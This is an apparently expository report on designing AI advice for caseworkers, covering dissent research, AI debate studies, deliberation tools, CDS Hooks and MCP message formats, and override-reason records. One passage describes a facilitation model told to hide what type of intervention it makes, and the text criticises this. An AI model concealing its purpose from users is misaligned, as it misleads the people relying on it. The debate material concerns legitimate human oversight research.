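Some research on groups suggests that being told to object is itself the problem. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people used computers to discuss compensation for an injury in what they believed were groups of four, but the other members' messages were scripted. Some participants met a dissenter who seemed to believe in a high award, and others met one who made the same arguments as a devil's advocate, at the experimenter's request.

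People who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) asked groups to solve a management problem in the second experiment of *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Only sincere dissent led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. A devil's advocate did not have this effect even when everyone knew she believed what she was arguing.

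These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, but other work comes closer to measuring whether decisions were right. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that confirmed their view. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members disagreed at the start solved it more often, even when no member had initially preferred the right candidate.

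Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could supply genuine opposition, but a model instructed to object is at least as much an assigned dissenter as the ones Nemeth described. An objection that appears on every claim, whether the leading option is right or wrong, is not evidence either way, like the matching name and birth date. It can still lead a caseworker to a useful document.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* also instructs the model not to reveal what type of intervention it is making. Hiding this might make assigned dissent more effective, if people react to machines as they did to Nemeth's dissenters. But it would mislead the caseworker about why the objection was raised, which is hard to justify in a public office.

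### A second model

A second model can supply an objection that depends on the case. The office runs it on the same claim without telling it to object or showing it the first model's answer, and the caseworker sees a dissenting view only if the two disagree. The office has to buy and check a second system, and staff have to spend time on the disagreements.

The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of the 400 weekly claims about whether to suspend payment. The table compares what happens if their mistakes are unrelated with what happens if the second model repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes.

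| | Unrelated mistakes | 60% shared |
|---|---|---|
| First model's mistakes that the second exposes | 36 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Claims on which they disagree | 72 | 32 |
| Claims on which they agree | 328 | 368 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

In both columns the first model is wrong in half of the disagreements, so a caseworker who looked only at the disagreements could not tell that the models shared so many errors. Those errors are in the agreed answers, which nobody has a reason to question, but random checks of agreed claims would reveal them.

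*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence on variety among AI judges. The researchers gave the judges true or false background beliefs, then had panels of seven discuss questions about science and technology. When all seven ran on the same model, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%, but the drop was not significant. When the judges used a mixture of models and personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the researchers planted the beliefs, the experiment does not show how often different models make the same mistake unprompted.

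Two different models can still make the same error if they use the same data. If the payroll feed leaves out the insurance number, neither model can detect the mismatch. In this case, a second data source, such as the employer's own records, would add more independence than a second model.

### Debate between two models

In a *debate*, two models each defend an assigned answer, replying to each other over several rounds, and a person picks the winner. Researchers developed debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

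Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about stories that only the models could read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, with 507 people across five experimental conditions. The table gives the share of correct answers.

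| Study | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (60% with no help) | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before and after | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better in each study, but its large advantage in the first came from a setting unlike the office, where a caseworker can open the file. In the newest study, the debate group started lower, so part of its gain may be a return towards the 50% expected from guessing. The single adviser is also a weak comparison, since it is wrong half the time.

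Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They told 192 people that a model was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants had to read the model's arguments for both answers before they could question it freely. This requirement had no overall advantage, although it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

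Debate is also slow. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes each, which would leave four minutes of a full review for reading the file.

One objection to debate is that giving both sides equal space can make a settled question look open, a problem known as *false balance*. The COVID-19 claims are a fair test of this because experts had established the answers from published research. Among people with mainstream views on the disease, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates, so balance did not mislead them on average. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, losing about 13% of the answers they had right at the start. An office should not stage a debate on a claim where every field matches a job the claimant has declared, because it would risk such errors with little to gain.

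A fluent objection with nobody to answer it is more dangerous. In 223 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, a single adviser argued against the person's first answer. When the adviser was right, people corrected 74.7% of their wrong answers. When it was wrong, they abandoned 50.7% of their right ones. If a person is right a proportion *p* of the time, and an adviser always argues for the opposite answer, gains and losses balance when

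0.747 × (1 − p) = 0.507 × p, which gives p = 0.60.

At those rates, a devil's advocate that always opposed the first judgment would reduce the accuracy of anyone who was right more than about 60% of the time. A one-sentence objection would probably persuade fewer people than three rounds of argument, whether their first judgment was right or wrong. Still, the rates are a strong reason to show an objection only when something in the file supports it.

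Links to evidence may help too. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only those. A benefits office could require every objection to cite a field or document. This would remove invented facts, but it would not catch a bad inference drawn from an accurate quotation.

### Discussing the decision point by point

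A person may agree with part of an AI's case and reject the rest. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for discussing such partial disagreements, tested on applications to a graduate school. The person first rates how much each attribute, such as grades or reference letters, raises or lowers the chance of admission. The system then shows its own ratings, highlights the largest difference and prompts the person to justify their rating. It replies with figures from past applications, and either the person or the system can change a rating.

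The system's new rating is a weighted average:

new rating = [(1 − U) × AI's rating + S × person's rating] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 20 percentage points, the person thinks they subtract 10, and U is 0.4. The AI's rating drops to 5 points if the person's argument is strong (S = 0.6), but only to 12.5 if it is weak (S = 0.2).

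A language model sets S by scoring qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence. Its scores agreed well with the researchers' own, but a clear argument can still be wrong. A caseworker who argued persuasively about typing errors could therefore make the system withdraw a correct objection. The office should keep the AI's original rating, because otherwise it will look as though the caseworker and the AI agreed from the start.

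In the experiment, 153 people judged four applications each. Some used this system, some saw a recommendation with an explanation after making their own prediction, and some worked alone.

| Measure | Discussion | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 32% | 29% |

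The last difference was not significant, so discussion seems to have reduced over-reliance without making people reject good advice much more often. But Ma and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy over people working alone. They also chose borderline applications on which people and the AI tended to disagree and each was right only 50–60% of the time, so the benefit may be smaller on ordinary cases.

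The method is tiring. In a pilot with eight to ten applications, participants' engagement fell after three or four, so the main experiment used only four. People who discussed the cases were less satisfied than those who worked alone, and one complained about having to find evidence to prove a point. A caseworker might manage a few such discussions a week, but not 80.

### Keeping a colleague's objection

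Nemeth's results suggest that an objection works better when the person raising it believes it. An office can apply this by asking two caseworkers to judge a claim separately, recording any disagreement in the objector's own words, and showing it to whoever makes the final decision. Each claim would need a second review, so doing this for all 80 claims would take another 20 hours a week.

People should record their judgments before any discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate votes of people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Live discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

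This method fails when the person with doubts stays quiet, which is more likely if the others are senior. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways for an AI system to help. In one, the system wrote its own counterarguments to the majority. In the other, a junior member could privately send the system an objection, which it would paraphrase and post as its own. The second method protects the objector's identity, but it often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied. It also makes a sincere objection look like an assigned one, and the paraphrase may change the objection's meaning.

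Counterarguments from a machine may make it easier to speak up. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant who had disagreed with the group described feeling less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another participant thought it was better to save the effort if the outcome was going to be the same. Neither remark shows that decisions improved. People who object openly also need protection from reprisal.

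### Weighted argument graphs

All of these methods produce text, and it can be hard to tell how much a conclusion depends on any one claim in the text. *Quantitative bipolar argumentation* stores each argument as a separate item with a strength, and records which arguments support or attack each other. If a person rejects or adds an argument, software recalculates the strengths.

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, work through an invented fault in a building's ventilation unit. The possible causes are a faulty sensor and a loose damper linkage. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and the software repeatedly updates its strength:

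new strength = sig(base score + 0.3 × sum of supporters − 0.3 × sum of attackers)

The function sig(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−u) keeps the result between 0 and 1. One argument for the sensor is a fault code, with a base score of 0.70. Its supporters start at 0.65 and 0.80, and its two attackers at 0.75 each. The first update gives

sig(0.70 + 0.3 × 1.45 − 0.3 × 1.50) = sig(0.685) = 0.665.

The strengths of the neighbouring arguments also change, so the software repeats the calculation ten times, and this argument's strength settles at 0.683. Each cause's score is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it. The sensor scores 0.907, narrowly ahead of the linkage at 0.839.

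A reviewer then sees that one argument for the sensor relies on a service bulletin that does not cover this unit's serial number. The reviewer rejects that argument and adds one against the sensor, based on a technician's note that replacing it did not clear the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.016, and the linkage becomes the leading explanation. By the same formula, the rejection alone would have lowered the sensor's score to about −0.04, which is enough to change the result.

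The housing-benefit case shows a weakness in the method. Suppose two arguments, each with a base score of 0.6, support the view that the wages are the claimant's. One is that the name and birth date match, and the other is that insurance numbers often contain typing errors. The mismatched insurance number counts against the view, with a base score of 0.8. The view scores 0.70. If the caseworker rejects the unsourced remark about typing errors, the score falls to −0.05. If the software then splits the match into two arguments, one for the name and one for the birth date, each with a base score of 0.6, the score returns to 0.70 without any new evidence.

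Akhtar and Freeman recognise this problem of related evidence. They chose the base scores in their example for illustration, and they have not measured whether the method improves decisions. An office would do better to use the graph to show which arguments a caseworker rejected and why, and leave the choice of action to the caseworker.

### The objection in the housing-benefit case

In this case, ordinary software can present the dissenting view without a language model. It can compare the two insurance numbers and, if they differ, display one sentence above the three actions: "The insurance number on this payroll entry is not the claimant's." Because the sentence appears only when it is true, it has evidential weight (about −2.5 in the earlier example), unlike a devil's advocate's objection. The office can show it with the rest of the evidence, after the caseworker has recorded a first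 judgment.

A second caseworker could review only the claims where the first wants to suspend payment. If that happens on 20 of the 80 claims and each review takes 15 minutes, the extra work is five hours a week. The second caseworker should not see the first one's choice. If they disagree, a supervisor can read both sets of reasons, or ask the employer whose number it is.

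## Specifying the messages between the AI system and the decision-maker

The sentence about the insurance number can help only if it reaches the caseworker's screen. Often one program produces the advice and another displays it, and the two may come from different suppliers. An *interface specification* defines what triggers a message between them, which fields the message must contain and which values each field can take. If the specification has a field for a recommended action but none for an objection, the first program may never send the objection.

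### How CDS Hooks works

HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes a specification of this kind for hospitals called *CDS Hooks* (CDS stands for clinical decision support). The hospital's record system (the *client*) exchanges messages with a program that gives advice (the *service*). The messages are in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values.

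An exchange begins with a *hook*, an event in the clinician's work such as opening a patient's chart or signing an order. The client sends the service the name of the hook, a unique identifier for this occurrence and the *context*. For an opened chart, the context includes the user and the patient. The client can also send data that the service requested in advance, such as the patient's latest blood test. Services should reply in about half a second.

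The reply contains a list of *cards*, which is empty if the service has no advice. These are a card's main fields:

| Field | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `uuid` | A unique identifier for the card | No |
| `summary` | One sentence of under 140 characters | Yes |
| `detail` | A longer explanation | No |
| `indicator` | Urgency: info, warning or critical | Yes |
| `source` | Where the guidance comes from | Yes |
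| `suggestions` | Changes the user can accept, such as a different dose; the service can mark a suggestion as recommended | No |
| `selectionBehavior` | Whether the user can pick at most one suggestion or any number | If there are suggestions |
| `overrideReasons` | A list of reasons to offer a user who rejects the card | No |
| `links` | Web pages or apps with more information | No |

A reply can also include *system actions*, which the client may apply without anyone's approval. A suspension sent as a system action would not be a joint decision, so a benefits office should ban system actions that stop a payment.

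After the user acts on a card, the client can send the service a *feedback message*. It contains the card's identifier, the outcome (accepted or overridden) and the time. If the user accepted any suggestions, the message identifies them. If the user overrode the card, the message can include a reason code, a written comment or both.

### The current version and the next one

The current version, 2.0.1, dates from March 2025, according to HL7's *Search CDS Hooks Specification* (2025). HL7's *Change Log* lists no substantive changes since version 2.0, which introduced the feedback message. Cardon (2019), in *Hook-response*, had asked for a way to report whether a user had applied, acknowledged, hidden or rejected a suggestion. Another developer replied that HL7 had removed an earlier reporting feature, reportedly because services were not using it. The feedback message still has no outcome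 for "acknowledged" or "hidden".

Version 3.0 of CDS Hooks appears to be close to publication. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026), generated on 24 November, includes a request to publish it. Most of the specification would move from trial use to *normative* status, meaning that HL7 considers it ready to be finalized.

In version 2.0.1, a user who accepts a suggestion accepts every action in it. The new card format, set out in HL7's *CDSHooks Response*, lets a service offer the actions separately. But the new feedback format, in HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, still identifies only the suggestion, so auditors can't tell from the standard feedback message which actions the user accepted. Suppose a suggestion to suspend housing benefit contains two actions, stopping the payment and sending the claimant a letter. If a caseworker stopped the payment without sending the letter, the message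 would look the same as if they had done both.

HL7's *CDSHooks Discovery Response* shows that services will also be able to publish the version of CDS Hooks and of the hook they use. Neither version number identifies the model that produced the advice. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) describes a separate HL7 guide, then about to go to a vote, for labelling health data that came from AI to show when, how and by which algorithm it was produced.

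Version 2.0.1 has no standard list of override reasons. HL7's *Non-Adherence Reason Codes* (2025), part of the draft that HL7 put to a vote, proposes 29 reasons in six groups, ranging from "action already completed" to "too costly". The proposal is based on a report by Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*. One of the reasons is that the user needs more information before acting, which fits the housing-benefit case well.

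### Sent, displayed and read

CDS Hooks lets a user dismiss a card without giving a reason. The client then reports only that the user overrode the card, and when. Version 3.0 adds a check that an override reason contains a code or a comment, but giving a reason is still optional. A practical argument for keeping it optional is that required reasons take time and are often poor. Without a reason, however, an auditor cannot tell whether the user considered the card or dismissed it automatically.

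The specification also leaves it to the client whether to show a card, and the client can hide the `detail` of a non-urgent card until the user clicks a link. If a card contains a link that opens automatically, the user may never see the card. HL7 allows this flexibility because several services can respond to the same event, and only the client has all their cards.

An auditor needs separate evidence for three events. A message is *sent* when it leaves the service, *displayed* when its text is visible on the user's screen, and *read* when the user has taken it in. The service's log can prove only that the message was sent. The client can report what it displayed and for how long, but CDS Hooks has no field for this. No log can prove that a message was read, since it may stay on screen for ten minutes while the clinician is in another room. Opening a linked document is better evidence of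 attention than display time, though people also skim documents they open.

Even an explicit dismissal suggests only that the card's summary was on screen, not that its hidden detail was. If the mismatched insurance number were in the detail of an "info" card, a caseworker could dismiss the card without the number ever appearing on screen.

Missing feedback is harder still to interpret. Clients do not report cards that users ignore, partly because a user may act on them later. They also send nothing about an accepted suggestion if it or its card has no identifier, and some clients and services do not support feedback at all. Suppose a service sends 400 cards and receives 240 acceptances and 60 overrides. The override rate among the answered cards is

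60 ÷ 300 = 20%.

If users saw the other 100 and ignored them, they declined the advice on 160 of 400 cards, or 40%. The feedback messages alone cannot show which figure is more accurate.

The feedback message has no field for the user either. The original request normally identifies the person who triggered the hook, but if the card stays on the chart and a colleague dismisses it, the feedback does not show that a different person responded.

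### A message for the housing-benefit case

A benefits office could design a message that closes some of these gaps. The example below is the full version, which goes into the stored record.

```json
{
  "message_id": "m-20418-1",
  "format_version": "1.0",
  "claim_id": "20418",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:14:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z",
  "model_version": "claims-4.2",
  "options": [
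    {"id": "continue", "label": "Continue payment", "probability": 0.11},
    {"id": "employer", "label": "Ask the employer"},
    {"id": "documents", "label": "Request documents", "probability": 0.27},
    {"id": "suspend", "label": "Suspend payment", "probability": 0.62},
    {"id": "none", "label": "None of these"}
  ],
  "evidence": [
    {"id": "e1", "document": "payroll-8813", "version": 1,
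     "fields": ["name", "birth_date", "insurance_number"]},
    {"id": "e2", "document": "claim-form-20418", "version": 3,
     "fields": ["name", "birth_date", "insurance_number"]}
  ],
  "dissent": [
    {"text": "The insurance number on this payroll entry is not the claimant's.",
     "author": {"type": "rule", "id": "number-check-1.3"},
     "evidence": ["e1", "e2"]}
  ],
  "withheld": [
    {"field": "options.probability",
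     "reason": "Would reveal the recommendation"}
  ]
}
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `message_id` | Lets the reply refer to this exact message; compulsory here, unlike a card's identifier in CDS Hooks |
| `format_version` | Tells software which version of the message rules to apply |
| `claim_id` | Identifies the claim |
| `created`, `expires` | When the system produced the message, and when the caseworker can no longer decide from it |
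| `model_version` | Identifies the model that produced the probabilities |
| `options` | The actions in screen order, each with an `id` for software, a `label` for the caseworker and, where the model scored it, a `probability` |
| `evidence` | The documents to show side by side, each with an `id`, its `version` and the `fields` to display |
| `dissent` | The objection's `text`, its `author` and the `evidence` it cites |
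| `withheld` | Each `field` the office keeps off the screen, and the `reason` |

"Ask the employer" and "None of these" have no probability because the model scored only the other three actions. The message includes document versions because files change. If the claimant later corrects a form, an auditor can still find the version the caseworker had.

The `author` entry has a `type`, which can be a rule, a model or a person, and an `id` that identifies which one. An auditor needs both to judge how much weight an objection deserved. Here they show that the sentence came from a rule and not from a language model told to object.

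Listing a field under `withheld` does not hide it. If the full message went to the caseworker's computer, a software fault or a curious user could expose the 0.62. The office should therefore store the full message and send that computer a copy without the probabilities. A later reader can then tell from the list that the caseworker never saw them.

The expiry time limits how long old advice stays in use. CDS Hooks has no such field, and HL7 has asked implementers how best to handle stale guidance. In the example, the caseworker has until Friday evening to use the advice, and then the software has to run the model again. The software should never treat expiry as a decision to suspend. Because the employer could correct the payroll entry on Wednesday, the software should also check for new document versions whenever the caseworker opens the claim.

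A hospital could put similar fields in the reserved `extension` field of CDS Hooks. But HL7 does not require clients to support any particular extension, so an objection placed there might never appear.

The caseworker's software sends back a reply:

```json
{
  "message_id": "m-20418-1",
  "user": "caseworker-17",
  "first_judgment": {"option": "documents", "time": "2026-12-02T10:03:12Z"},
  "displayed": {"parts": ["evidence", "dissent"], "time": "2026-12-02T10:03:14Z"},
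  "outcome": "decided",
  "choice": "documents",
  "reason": {"code": "need-more-info", "comment": "Numbers differ. Payslip requested."},
  "time": "2026-12-02T10:15:40Z"
}
```

The `message_id` links the reply to the advice, and `user` identifies the person who acted. The `first_judgment` entry holds the `option` they clicked before the evidence opened and the `time` of the click. The `displayed` entry lists the `parts` of the message that the software then showed, and when. The `outcome` can be "decided", "dismissed", "expired" or "display failed", so a technical fault is not mistaken for a person's choice. The last three fields give the final `choice`, the `reason` as a `code` and a `comment`, and the time of the decision. With the recommendation hidden, the caseworker cannot know whether a choice overrides it, so the office would have to ask for a reason on every full review.

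### What software can check

Software can reject a message that breaks a rule about its form, but it cannot tell whether the contents are true.

| Software can check that | It cannot check that |
|---|---|
| The probabilities add up to 1 | Suspension is right in 62% of such claims |
| The options have different identifiers | The list includes the right action |
| Every objection cites a listed document | The document supports the objection |
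| The first judgment came before the evidence display | The caseworker had not already seen the file elsewhere |
| The reply arrived before the expiry time | The evidence was still correct |
| The reason is not blank | It is the caseworker's real reason |

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the fields and their permitted values. Ordinary JSON schemas can require a field or limit a probability to between 0 and 1. Checking the sum of the probabilities or matching an objection to its documents takes a little extra code. HL7 writes such rules as short formulas. In version 3.0, one rule rejects an "accepted" outcome that does not identify a suggestion, and another rejects an override reason that has neither a code nor a comment. The second rule would accept any comment, even a single full stop.

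When a strict check rejects a message, for example because a probability is missing, the software should still send the claim to a caseworker, with a note that no advice is available. Otherwise a formatting error could leave a claimant's case untouched for weeks.

### How AI agents ask for input

AI agents also have to stop and ask people for choices or approval. The most widely used specification for this is probably the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to other software. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. When a tool needs an answer from a person, it pauses and returns its questions, and the client retries the request once it has the answers (Model Context Protocol, *Multi-round-trip requests*). Since the July 2026 version, a tool can ask only while it is handling a request, so every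 question traces back to something the user or their agent started (Model Context Protocol, 2026), much as the hook identifier links a card to an event in the clinic.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets the rules for the questions. A tool can send a form with text boxes, numbers, yes-or-no questions and choices from a list. The form has to be flat, so an answer cannot contain further fields. This works for the caseworker's reply, with a list for the action and a text box for the reason, but not for the advice. A choice in the list has a value and a title but no separate fields for its probability or evidence. The tool would have to put those into the accompanying text, where software could not check them.

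A form can also include default answers, which clients should fill in beforehand. If "suspend payment" were the default, it would act as a recommendation even though no field was labelled as one.

The client reports one of three responses. "Accept" means the user submitted the form, "decline" means they explicitly refused, and "cancel" means they dismissed it without choosing. MCP also uses "cancel" when the browser fails to load, so the response does not prove that anyone saw the form. If the tool sends a web link instead of a form, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so an auditor cannot count it as approval of what was on the page.

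The Agent Client Protocol lets an agent question the user through the program they are working in. It adopts the MCP design but fixes one of these problems. A client that cannot display a form must return an error instead of "decline" or "cancel", because those responses report a user's choice.

Approval requests can be much less structured. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), for messages between agents, lets an agent pause a task until it gets authorisation. In an example from AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the request has a task identifier, a status code, a time and one sentence, "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval." It includes no alternatives, evidence or expiry time. If a person approved the restart, an auditor would learn little about what that person had considered.

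MCP is stricter than CDS Hooks about identity because servers must tie each question to a particular client and user. But the answer still arrives through the client's software, and Model Context Protocol's *input_required* tells developers to treat the answer as untrusted and check it against a schema. The check can confirm that the answer has the right form, but not that a person gave it.

### Fixed and generated screens

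The same message can look different to different decision-makers, depending on their software. MCP lets clients present questions through any interface. Agent Client Protocol allows clients to leave out optional fields of a type they do not recognise and show the rest. If an office added its evidence panel as a new, optional type of field, a caseworker with updated software would see both insurance numbers, but a colleague with an older version might see neither. Making the field compulsory would produce an error on the older version, which is inconvenient but much safer.

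The differences can be larger if a language model designs a new screen for each claim. This could help with unusual claims, for example by showing a letter about identity theft next to the payroll entry when the standard screen has no place for it. But the model might also put the mismatch at the top for one caseworker and below a long summary for another. If the two then disagreed, a supervisor could not tell whether the disagreement came from their judgment or from the different screens. Comparisons of override rates between caseworkers would have the same problem.

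An office can test for this by generating the screen for one claim 20 times and counting how often both insurance numbers are visible without scrolling. If one of the 20 screens didn't show both, the same rate across 80 full reviews a week would affect four claims.

Payroll mismatches are similar enough to use a fixed screen, with the options, documents and objection always in the same places. A model could still add material in a separate panel below them. Caseworkers who need larger text or a screen reader should get tested versions with the same content in the same order. The software should always save what it displayed, because the message that produced a generated screen is not enough to reconstruct it.

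## Recording the person's choice and reasons

In the housing-benefit case, the caseworker's reply to the system includes a reason for requesting documents. How useful that reason is depends partly on the form that asks for it, and a designer has four choices to make:

- ask for reasons only when people override the system, or also when they accept its advice;
- offer a list of codes, a box for free text, or both;
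- ask before the person chooses an action or afterwards;
- make the reason compulsory or optional.

The table shows two entries a caseworker might make for the same decision.

| | Useless entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Request documents | Request documents |
| Code | Other | Need more information |
| Comment | "Reviewed, OK" | "Payroll insurance number differs from claim form. Payslip requested." |

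Software that only rejects blank reasons would accept both entries. The useful entry names a fact that an auditor can look up in the file. The other would fit any of the week's 400 claims, so a caseworker could write it without opening any of them.

### What people enter

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where drug-ordering software has long prompted doctors to give a reason when they override an alert. The alerts usually come from fixed rules rather than AI, but the doctors see the same kind of form.

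*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 4.2 million medication alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. They had to pick a reason from a menu, but one option was "No overridden reason selected", which they picked for 38% of overrides. For another 43% they picked "Physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. They typed their own entry for 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

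These doctors had little reason to take the form seriously. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and most of the alerts were about duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several. Pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 244 appropriate. The sample did not reflect the overall mix of alerts, but it shows that doctors can enter a worthless reason for a sound decision.

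A sensible-looking reason can also be false. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They judged 338 of the overrides appropriate, then checked whether patients' charts supported the reasons given for those.

| Reason the prescriber chose | Overrides checked | Borne out by the chart |
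|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |

The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so others may have done better. The pattern still makes sense, because "will monitor" is a promise that nobody can check when the doctor clicks it. The screen even let doctors order follow-up tests immediately. In a benefits office, "will ask for payslip" would have the same weakness unless choosing it also sent the letter asking for the payslip.

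Prescribers in that study chose "other" without explaining it 80 times, but in 70 of those cases the reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes. A blank explanation therefore doesn't mean the person had no reason.

A reason can be true and still not justify the decision. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied warnings about prescribing certain drugs to people with poor kidney function, in the same group of practices. For 180 of 250 overrides, the prescriber's reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past. Reviewers judged only 58 of those (32%) appropriate. A patient may well have tolerated a drug in the past, but that doesn't show it is still safe if their kidneys have since got worse.

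Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, including the two from the Harvard practices. The most common reasons for overriding an alert were "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated before", but the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. An auditor therefore learns very little from these stock reasons about whether an override was sound.

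Better lists of override reasons may help. The US taxonomy by Boxwala and colleagues sorts such reasons into six domains. The invented examples in the right-hand column show how a benefits office might adapt these domains.

| Domain | Example for a payroll flag |
|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to this patient | The wages belong to someone else |
| The advice came in an unsuitable context | A colleague is already reviewing the claim |
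| The user disagrees with the evidence | The payroll entry contains an error |
| The user is concerned about the outcome | The claimant could lose the tenancy |
| The advice conflicts with the patient's preferences | The claimant prefers to bring documents in person |
| The advice is inconvenient or not feasible | The employer has closed |

Standard wording makes reasons easier to count. Boxwala and colleagues found that one concept could appear as "Inaccurate allergy" in one place and "Allergy is erroneous" in another. Some of their suggested reasons include a blank, such as "Contraindication: ____", which combines a countable code with a specific fact. They developed the wording with advice from four interviewees and their own working group, and recommend pilot tests in health systems. A list of override reasons has no entries for people who agree with the advice.

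### When only disagreement needs a reason

If people have to justify overriding the AI's recommendation but not accepting it, accepting is less work. This gives a caseworker who is unsure and in a hurry a reason to accept the recommendation that is unrelated to the claim.

The UK Home Office has used a tool with this design, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends enforcement actions, such as preparing someone for removal from the country. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a campaign group, describes it from training manuals and other documents released under freedom of information law. Caseworkers had to give an explanation to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. Under several sets of rules, they also had longer to reverse a rejection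 than an acceptance.

According to the manuals, the reasons help the Home Office find faults in its rules and data. But when a caseworker accepts a bad recommendation, the form has no question about the fault behind it. The reasons given for rejections were not very informative either, because staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, according to a Home Office evaluation that recommended changing the list of reasons.

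Privacy International argues that the design encourages rubber-stamping and points out that the same evaluation reported an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. Acceptance may have risen because the recommendations were better or because rejecting them took more effort, and the evaluation's summary figure does not distinguish between these explanations.

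People can also avoid open disagreement by changing what goes into the system. RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff code up to 43 items about the prisoner, a program calculates a risk level, and about 100 "validators" decide whether that level fits. According to a Catalan justice official cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the validators' decision matches the program's result in at least 95% of cases.

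Martínez Cristóbal, a Spanish academic, argues that such tools have led professionals to disregard their own judgment. But some of the agreement may come from staff adjusting what they enter to get the score they want. In focus groups that Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) ran for *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, justice department professionals described sometimes "compensating" a high value on one item with a low value on another, so that the final score matched their own view. In the scoring formula that the study reproduces, hostility and a lack of money each have a weight of 3, so a lower value for one can cancel a higher value for the other.

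That override would appear in the record as agreement, and the recorded inputs would be false. The focus groups included only six such professionals, too few to show how common the practice is. The head of Eticas, which audited RisCanvi, told Euronews (2024) that there was no data on how staff handle the tool's suggestions. The professionals also worried that judges might discard their reports in favour of the score, which would give them a motive to manipulate the score instead of disputing it. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) train replacement models on thousands of past RisCanvi evaluations. If staff had altered some of those codings to fit their own views, a new model would learn from the altered versions.

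There is a case for making overrides harder, which is that many of them are wrong. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 9.7 of every 100 decisions were correct overrides and 20.8 were incorrect ones. If extra effort had deterred half of each, accuracy would have risen from 63.9% to

75 − 10.4 + 4.85 = 69.5%.

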